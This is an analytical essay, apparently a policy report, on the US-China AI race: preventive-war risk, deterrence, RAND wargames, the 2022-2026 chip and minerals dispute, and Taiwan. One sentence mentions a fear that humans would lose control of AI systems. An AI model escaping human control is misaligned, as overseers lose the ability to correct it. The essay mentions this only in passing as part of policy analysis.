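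The same uncertainty would affect how states interpret setbacks. If each side was known to sabotage the other and Vesk's training run failed, Vesk would have to decide whether its engineers had made a mistake or Norland had attacked. If Vesk wrongly blamed Norland, it might retaliate and turn an ordinary technical failure into a crisis. This could not happen in the contest, where setbacks only change the odds.

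In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose making AI systems harder to disrupt and preparing defences against whatever weapons a rival develops with AI. A state that could survive coming second would have less reason to attack or panic. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Frelinger says that because the race is all about expectations for the future, it leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding and self-induced fear.

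### Would AGI overturn nuclear deterrence?

The motive to attack depends heavily on what a state could do with AGI. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of this debate, argues in the same collection as Mueller that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. A first strike would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon in one attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or deliver bombs in other ways. He thinks a perfect missile defence is just as unlikely. If he is right, a state that loses the AGI race keeps its nuclear deterrent against invasion and has much less reason to fight over a setback.

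Fearon's argument concerns what AGI could do, while Mueller stresses what leaders believe about it. A government might attack first because it wrongly expected its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons with AGI. In the late 1950s, the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles led the United States to build weapons, but not to use them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, weigh the reasons for and against expecting preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Attacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that appears harmless. But American leaders accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think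 a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

That last point is the closest any of this work comes to linking an AI race with a military theatre. But it is a judgement that a race would worsen an existing dispute, and Rendall and colleagues offer no evidence that a setback in AI changes what a government is willing to do in the Taiwan Strait.

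They also object to Fearon's question of how anyone can define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of, replying that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. This is a fair warning against ruling out threats because they are hard to imagine, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is feasible. A defender's AI might also invent protections that nobody can imagine today. Their case against racing doesn't depend on this argument, because they also fear that humans would lose control of the AI.

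Two other essays in the RAND collection imply opposite views of setbacks. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do. A setback that prolonged that period would then be bad for everyone. Miles Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, so the same delay would be welcome if they used it to take more care. In the contest, though, a delay reduces the pressure only if it affects the laggard, because delaying the leader narrows the gap and makes both speed up.

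Much of this also assumes that AGI is Beijing's main goal in AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes China as pursuing several aims, with AGI growing in importance but not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might prove slow or unworkable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American progress closely, but notes that influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share those doubts may not care much when an American model disappoints.

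### What the exercises found

Role-playing exercises let people react to events without first expressing their goals as numbers. The best-documented exercise on this topic is RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times and describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

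Participants often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to government data. They also spent much of their time discussing whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who believed it would wanted a more aggressive response, even if that might undermine stability with China. Those most worried about safety were more willing to sacrifice some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

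These results fit the view that beliefs about AGI drive both acceleration and escalation. But the same people stated the beliefs and recommended the policies in one discussion, so a participant who already wanted to confront China could have adopted a belief that justified doing so. The scenario also begins with a Chinese push forward and an American breakthrough, so it shows how Americans might respond to a rival's ambition rather than its failure.

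RAND's Breakwater game deals more directly with attacks on a rival's programme. Its designers ask when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other side, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. That is sensible because a new game mostly reveals possibilities its designers had overlooked, and it can't yet show how likely an attack is.

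A related series of games covered Chinese attacks on the United States. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games, researchers ran seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026 with players who included former federal officials. In the scenario, China exploited American anger over AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. This supports Mueller's concern about attribution, but the designers wrote the attacks into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would carry them out.

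RAND used an earlier game, Tsunami, to explore how national leaders might handle AGI while facing economic, military and cultural problems at home and abroad. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about game design as much as about how states behave.

Serving officials have also simulated an AI race. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, organised a simulation in the White House Situation Room that covered possible trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The simulation's results are classified. They might reveal more about official thinking than a public game does, but they would show only how Americans expected China to act.

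### An exercise that would test spillover

These models and exercises all rely on assumptions or on the judgements of mostly Western participants, and none tests whether a setback in AI changes a state's conduct in a military theatre. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That exercise would test escalation over AI itself, but not the link to a separate crisis.

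An exercise could adapt the two-turn format of Two Moonshots to test the effect of a rival's setback. In the first turn, a randomly chosen half of the groups would learn that their rival had lost access to advanced chips or that its largest training run had failed. The other half would read a report of similar length about normal progress. In the second turn, every group would face the same crisis over a blockaded island. If the groups that had read about the setback used force more often, the setback would be the likely cause. Asking players beforehand to estimate their rival's resolve and strength would help show whether they thought it less willing to fight or less able to.

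Six sessions would be too few. If three of the six groups chose force, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that they were exactly the three that read about the setback, even if reading about it had no effect. A less clear split would prove very little. Researchers would need dozens of groups, preferably including some made up of Chinese officials or scholars, because Americans playing Chinese leaders can show only what Americans expect those leaders to do.

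## The US-China chip dispute, 2022 to 2026

The United States and China have been setting back each other's AI industries since October 2022. Washington restricts China's purchases of advanced chips, and Beijing restricts the supply of minerals that American factories need. The apparent advantage has shifted several times. Both countries' AI industries still grew quickly throughout, and neither government is known to have responded to a loss of chips or minerals with military force.

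### From the first controls to the Busan truce

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. China looked like the weaker side, and its officials repeatedly called in talks for the controls to be lifted. They also tried bargaining linkage at a May 2024 meeting on AI safety in Geneva, where they tied progress to an easing of the controls, according to former American officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

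Washington tightened its chip export controls instead. China retaliated in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, so American buyers had few other sources of it.

In 2025 the United States began to look weaker. China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements in April, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and broader controls in October (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built the H20 chip to comply with earlier American rules. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in the spring but had reversed the ban by July.

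The order of events suggests that the rare earth controls worked, but the US had other motives for its reversal. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) describes an administration that wanted a trade deal and was listening to technology companies. Some Republican senators argued that banning second-rate chips would only make China produce its own sooner. A Chinese official who credited the reversal to Nvidia's lobbying would have learned much less about American resolve than one who credited it to rare earths.

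Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. China suspended its ban on mineral exports and its newest rare earth controls for about a year, and the two sides paused some tariffs. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), there was also a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals kept arriving.

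### Three summits and a new rule

The two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, their negotiators extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, as ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. The governments also listed about $30 billion of goods on each side for tariff cuts, according to Associated Press' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). They launched a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

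Chip controls hardly came up in Washington. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken national-security controls "off the table", and China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention them. Beijing was no longer making AI safety talks conditional on chip concessions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that China had become more confident in its own chip industry. If he is right, China dropped the linkage because it needed those concessions less. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought that neither government could risk being seen at home to concede anything.

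The calm ended on 16 November, when the Commerce Department released a rule on overseas data centres.

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting time on them abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires an American licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

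This time China looked like the loser. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. But the rule also exposed a disagreement within the Trump administration. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said when announcing the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted something milder. Asked about the disagreement, Trump said that neither side was wrong or right.

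China's ministries protested and threatened countermeasures. The easiest would have been to let the suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do", according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Nvidia had reinstated Huang the day before the extension, after Trump lobbied for it, though nothing shows that the two decisions were connected.

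| Turn | Who seemed weaker, and to whom | What that side did next | What its rival did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: US chip controls | China, to both governments | Built up its own industry, later banned some mineral exports | Tightened the controls |
| April 2025: Chinese rare earth controls | United States, to Beijing and to American critics | Banned the H20, then reversed the ban | Widened its controls in October |
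| October 2025: wider rare earth controls | United States, to the same observers | Agreed to the Busan truce | Suspended the wider controls |
| November 2026: US data centre rule | China, to investors | Protested, then kept minerals flowing | Proposed new tariffs |

Washington proposed the tariffs in the last row on 25 November. Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026) reports that they might start in February or March at 20% on many Chinese goods and could rise to 40% if talks fail. The proposal covers 14 economies, including China, so it is not clearly another move in the chip dispute. Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the Shenzhen summit did not extend the truce. In early December the truce was still due to expire on 10 January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

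### Did the setbacks speed anyone up?

Chinese chipmakers grew fast. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, but their sales may not fall. TrendForce had earlier forecast that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the server market also grew by 60%, from an index of 100 to 160, foreign sales would stay at about 34, while Chinese suppliers' sales would rise from 66 to 126.

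Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. About a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

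How large China looks next to the United States depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | China's figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chip company's output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | Under 4% |
| A leading AI data centre, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 (Horinger) | About 14 times as many (Colossus 2) | 7% |
| Capacity of all data centres | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

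The estimate for Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimated the site's power supply from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, then calculated that it could run between 36,000 and 141,000 chips. The last row is from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), whose firm sells its own estimates of Chinese capacity. They say that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Gigawatt figures also include ordinary data centres, and they measure electricity, which China has in abundance, rather than good chips, which it is short of.

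American growth was at least as striking. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with the records set mostly at American sites, according to Epoch AI. The largest in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents, which Horinger matched two years later. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Not all of this should be credited to the dispute, because data centres take years to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's buildings take about two years on average to go from a shell under construction to full operation. Most of the capacity that opened there in 2026 was therefore planned before the H20 ban. Those plans could still have been a response to the October 2022 controls, which came a year before the clearing began.

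Demand for AI was also rising everywhere. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu more than doubled their combined capital spending in a year, to $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but American companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips were expanding too. China had been subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. China's plan to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030 covers the whole economy, and would help AI whatever Washington did about chips.

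Beijing caused part of the fall in the foreign share. When Trump and Huang pushed to sell China the H200, a better chip than the H20, Chinese officials resisted, and later let only a few companies buy capped quantities. They were acting on a policy of self-reliance, though American bans may well have strengthened that policy.

Share prices give a cleaner test, because they react within hours. The day after the November 2026 rule, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%. Investors expected the rule to speed up Chinese chipmaking and slow down Chinese AI models. This was only one day's trading, and investors may be wrong, but the split suggests that losing a supplier can make a state work harder on a substitute while setting back the programme that relied on that supplier.

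CFR makes a similar point in arguing for the controls. It estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. On that estimate, even a much faster Chinese chip industry would not soon replace the computing power that the controls deny it. The simple contest between Norland and Vesk, in which each side chooses only how much to spend, can't represent this delay.

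### Retaliation in kind

No chip or mineral restriction since 2022 is known to have caused a military operation. China held several large exercises around Taiwan in those years, but Beijing tied them to Taiwanese politics and to the island's dealings with the United States. For example, China held a two-day live-fire exercise at the end of December 2025, less than two weeks after Washington approved $11 billion of arms for the island. The chip dispute was fairly quiet then, two months into the Busan truce.

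The events of December 2024 are weak evidence of a link between the chip dispute and Chinese military activity around Taiwan. Washington widened its chip controls on 2 December, and China banned mineral exports the next day. About a week later, Taiwanese officials reported some 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships at sea across the region. But a deployment that large takes more than a week to prepare, and Taiwan's president had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam, which Beijing had condemned. After the November 2026 rule, Chinese flights near Taiwan stayed low for the rest of that week, while China was hosting the Shenzhen summit.

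Four years without a military response are only partly reassuring. An attack would have been far out of proportion to the loss of some chips, so hardly anyone expected one. The two governments were also negotiating for most of 2025 and 2026, so there is little evidence of what either would have done if talks had collapsed.

The dispute spread to more goods. On 30 November 2026 China announced that it would require licences from 29 December to export certain legged robots and some parts and software for them. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the official reason is that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the step tit-for-tat, because the United States had restricted some foreign-made robots in July.

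The announcement came two weeks after the data centre rule, but the chip dispute may have had little to do with it. The controls specify weight, operating temperature and the ability to jump or climb, and officials probably began drafting such details before that rule came out. The controls also hurt Chinese companies, which shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. Shares in Unitree, one of the largest makers, fell by as much as 9%.

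### Arms sales as a bargaining item

The clearest connection between the economic dispute and a military theatre is the delayed $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which includes Patriot missiles and an air-defence radar system. Trump said in May that he could use the package as a bargaining chip with China, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. It was still on hold after the Washington summit, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reports that analysts expected a further wait because the leaders would meet twice more before the end of the year. Frequent summits make repeated delays more likely, since a sale might spoil the next meeting.

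Trump's remark is better evidence of bargaining linkage than historians usually get, but it covers only one side of the bargain. The Iran war may also have contributed to the delay. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said the administration had to consider "many factors", including that war.

According to a summary by UDN, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund and her co-authors argue that Chinese officials see the delay in the arms package as proof that they have a say over when Taiwan gets weapons. The longer the delay lasts, they argue, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. Glaser and her co-authors also think the delay makes American allies doubt Washington's commitments. They recommend immediately notifying Congress of a small part of the package, and expect China's response to be limited and temporary, partly because its response to the December 2025 sale was.

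That earlier response may have included the live-fire exercise, so "limited" is a broad term here. The claim about Chinese beliefs is also a judgement by outside experts. It is plausible because Washington gave way on the same issue where Beijing would apply the lesson, and lessons seem to carry over best between similar disputes. China should learn more about future arms sales from a delayed arms sale to Taiwan than from the end of a ban on the H20.

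### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. People draw opposite conclusions from this about the risk of war.

One argument, often called the "silicon shield", is that China's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories restrains it from attacking, because the more it relies on them, the more it would lose. A war would probably stop production even if no missile hit a factory, because the factories need foreign machines, chemicals, software and repairs. Chinese manufacturers that use Taiwanese chips would lose their supply, and a world recession would hurt China's exports.

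The opposing argument is that denying China the chips removes this restraint. The Institute for Progress forecast that nearly 40% of China's advanced compute would come from rented or smuggled hardware, much of it Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. If Washington enforces the November rule perfectly and stops the smuggling, China loses that compute in peacetime and no longer risks losing it in a war that shuts the factories.

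The United States would have far more to lose from a war. Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If a war cut Nvidia's output by nine-tenths and left Huawei's untouched, the ratio would fall to less than three to one. That might tempt a state losing an AI race, even if it had no hope of capturing a working factory. But the chips already installed in American data centres would keep running, so the American lead would shrink slowly.

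Both arguments can be right about the direction of the effect, even though they imply conflicting policies on whether Washington should sell chips to China. Their importance depends on how large China's chip losses would be relative to everything else at stake. In a war over Taiwan, China could lose much of its foreign trade and many thousands of lives, with some risk of nuclear war. Losing 40% of its advanced compute would be minor by comparison, unless Chinese leaders come to believe that AI will decide which country dominates the other.

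The record since 2022 doesn't settle whether cutting China off completely from the best chips would tempt it to attack Taiwan. China lost legal access to those chips that year and has not attacked, which is weak evidence against a strong temptation. But it could still rent chips abroad until November 2026, so full denial has barely begun. There is no publicly known Chinese document in which an invasion is considered in these terms. American reliance on Taiwan complicates the question because it gives the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, and Chinese planners presumably know this.

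### Did Beijing learn that pressure works?

Many American hawks think the United States has shown weakness since 2025. China restricted rare earth exports, and within months Washington was again allowing sales of the H20 chip to China, then agreed to a truce after Beijing tightened the restrictions. These hawks argue that Beijing now believes the United States gives way under economic pressure, and that it will apply more of it, perhaps over Taiwan.

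Others think the two countries have learned to hold back because each can badly hurt the other. The United States can cut off chips and China can cut off minerals, so each keeps its strongest measures in reserve. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says that Beijing is keeping the chip quarrel separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. This explanation doesn't require either side to have judged the other's character. GZERO Media uses both explanations in one article, arguing that Chinese retaliation made Trump back down and that economic interdependence makes a new cold war over AI unlikely.

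The events of 2025 are consistent with China having learned from concessions that pressure works, but mutual leverage would have produced the same concessions. November 2026 is more informative, because China could have restored its minerals ban simply by letting the suspension expire. That was an ideal chance to apply pressure if China was convinced that pressure works. It extended the suspension instead, which favours the mutual-leverage explanation.

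The extension supports this interpretation only modestly. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China had probably planned it before Huang's return. Xi also wants calm before a party congress in 2027, and two months is a short extension. A government that expected Trump to soften the rule after a private conversation in Miami would also have waited, though that expectation could come from past American concessions.

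Changes in leverage would better distinguish the two explanations. American companies are looking for gallium and rare earths from other sources. If Beijing has mainly learned a lesson about American resolve, it should keep making threats after those supplies arrive, at least until a threat fails. If leverage explains its behaviour, Chinese pressure should weaken as American dependence falls. The leverage explanation also implies that China would have less reason to withhold its minerals if it no longer needed Nvidia's chips, whatever Washington had conceded before.

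The subjects of China's demands would also help show whether Beijing is guided by its leverage over minerals or by a belief that Washington folds easily. Each cut-off encourages buyers to go elsewhere, so if leverage guides Beijing, it should save cut-offs for the matters it cares about most. If Beijing thinks Washington folds easily, it should ask for more after each concession, and on a wider range of issues. Researchers could list Chinese demands before and after the H20 reversal, the Busan truce and the arms delay, and check whether they grew. They would also need to check whether demands change when a new president takes office in 2029. If Beijing's lesson was about Trump personally, they should change then even if the trade in chips and minerals has not.

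Until internal Chinese assessments from the months after Busan appear, the closest thing to a test will come in January 2027, when the truce expires on the 10th and the suspension of the minerals ban ends on the 27th. If Washington enforces the data centre rule strictly and China still renews both, the case for mutual leverage will be stronger. If China lets both lapse and Washington then withdraws the rule, the hawks will have a third example to cite, and Beijing will be able to cite it too.
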